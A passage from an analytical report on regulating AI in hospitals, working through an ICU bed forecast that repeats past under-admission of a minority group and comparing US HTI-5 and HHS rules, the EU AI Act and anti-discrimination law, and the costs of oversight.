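| Information | Explain the system's accuracy and limits | Tell patients when a triage system helps to decide about them |

In the ICU example, the logging duty covers what the AI system did, but it may not cover the hospital's bed system, where an investigator would find a transfer that was entered late.

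The Act's oversight rules specifically name automation bias and require developers to help reviewers stay aware of it. But awareness is weak protection, since wrong advice misled even the specially trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

### A forecast that repeats past under-admission

Suppose a hospital trains a forecasting model on its past ICU admissions, and its staff used to admit patients from one ethnic minority less often than equally ill patients from the majority, perhaps because of language barriers or because minority patients arrived at busier times. Suppose also that each group has 100 patients, 20 of whom need intensive care.

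| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Needed intensive care | 20 | 20 |
| Went straight to intensive care | 18 | 12 |
| Forecast for the next 100 similar patients | 18 | 12 |
| Share of the need that the forecast misses | 10% | 40% |

The forecast predicts 30 admissions when 40 patients need a bed. If the hospital plans for 30, staff will have to turn some patients away. If they choose as they did before, most of those turned away will come from the minority. The new admissions then become training data for the next version.

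The usual tests would not reveal this. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, because 12% of minority patients go to intensive care, as predicted, and silent running would confirm that. The training data are also representative, since half of the patients come from each group. The fault is in treating admission as a measure of need. Removing ethnicity from the inputs may not help, because the model can learn much the same pattern from a patient's language or postcode.

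Finding the problem requires checking what happened to the patients who did not get an intensive care bed. In the example, 2 of the 82 majority patients sent to ordinary wards needed intensive care (2.4%), compared with 8 of the 88 minority patients (9.1%). If those patients later collapse or die on the ward, the difference will show up in the hospital's records. With only 200 patients, the difference could be due to chance, so the hospital would need more cases before drawing a conclusion.

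Who has to look depends on the country, the date and what the agent does.

If the American developer supplies the forecast as part of certified software, it must complete 31 disclosures and analyse risks to fairness. Both duties end on 28 December 2026. The developer could complete every disclosure honestly and still miss the fault, because its fairness figures would compare predictions with past admissions. The risk analysis is broader and more likely to catch the fault.

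**An American hospital** must identify the risk of discrimination if its forecast supports clinical decisions and takes a protected characteristic as an input. It must then reduce the risk of discrimination "resulting from the tool's use". Age is enough to trigger these duties, and most clinical forecasts use it, including the London surgical model. The natural reading of the quoted words is that they are not limited to age discrimination, though a hospital could argue for a narrower one. If the model uses no protected characteristic, the hospital is subject only to the general ban on discrimination.

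That ban may have become harder to enforce. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes an October 2026 rule on Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers race, colour and national origin. HHS will no longer use disparate impact, meaning a practice's unequal effects, to establish discrimination under Title VI. Nobody intended the forecast to disadvantage anyone, so its unequal effect would be the main evidence against it. The rule on decision tools belongs to a different law, but that law takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI. Going by its wording, the duty to make reasonable efforts should survive, because it does not depend on proving intent. However, one part of HHS relied on the non-discrimination rule to justify dropping the disclosures in the same month that the department narrowed the civil rights law behind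 that rule.

**The European developer** will have the most precise duty if the agent is high-risk. The AI Act requires it to examine training data for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and to state its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. The fault here is the use of admissions as a measure of need, and a developer would have to write that assumption down. The duty starts in December 2027 for a triage system and in August 2028 for a device.

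Under the EU AI Act, a hospital that uses a high-risk system must monitor it and, if the hospital controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and representative. Before using a triage system, a public hospital must also assess which groups the system could harm. The Act does not require this assessment for systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, which is an odd gap, since a device can disadvantage a group just as easily.

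If the European system only forecasts total demand, the AI Act does not require anyone to check whether it affects racial or ethnic groups unequally. The EU's 2000 directive on racial equality covers health care and forbids practices with unjustified unequal effects, even if unintended. But to rely on it, a patient would first have to discover that a forecast had played a part in their care. Some hospitals could not check for unequal effects because countries such as France tightly restrict the recording of ethnicity.

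### How much regulation does a bed forecast need?

The best argument for lighter rules is that hospitals already forecast beds, usually with worse methods. Before the pandemic, the emergency forecast at the London trust was clearly more accurate than the trust's usual rolling average. Hospitals don't have to document training data for a rolling average. If a better forecast needs months of paperwork, some hospitals will keep the rolling average, and its errors will affect patients. ONC adds that fewer requirements make it easier for new companies to enter the market. The EHR Association (2026), which represents established vendors, also welcomed much of HTI-5, so the rule evidently suits existing companies too.

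The published savings are less persuasive. HHS values them at $1.55 billion, but that is the present value of about $108 million a year forever, discounted at 7%. The total also covers every change in HTI-5, including the removal of criteria unrelated to AI. It therefore doesn't show what the disclosures for predictive tools cost, so a hospital committee can't use it to weigh that cost against their value.

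However, administrative software can greatly affect care without anyone examining it. Nonalgorithmic gives the example of WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states where AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the total to 84%. They therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. These were not all mistakes, since the system was meant to pass doubtful cases to people, but without the review, more than a fifth of all requests would have had a different result. The figures became public only because the government kept records and a campaign group sued to get them.

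A bed forecast has less power than a system that approves treatment, and putting every forecast through the process for a medical device would be excessive. The risk depends on how the hospital uses the forecast. If managers use it to plan next month's staff holidays, a yearly check of its errors is enough. If they use it to cancel operations or refuse transfers, the hospital should know how the developer defined need and should compare outcomes across groups for patients who did not get a bed. Most of that work uses data the hospital already has, and it would take an analyst days rather than months.

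Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 disclosures in their purchase contracts and to require them again with every model update. This would replace much of what HTI-5 removes, but whether a hospital gets these terms depends on its bargaining power. A large health system can insist on them, while a rural hospital with a 12-bed ICU may have to accept the standard terms of a company that supplies more than 40% of the market.
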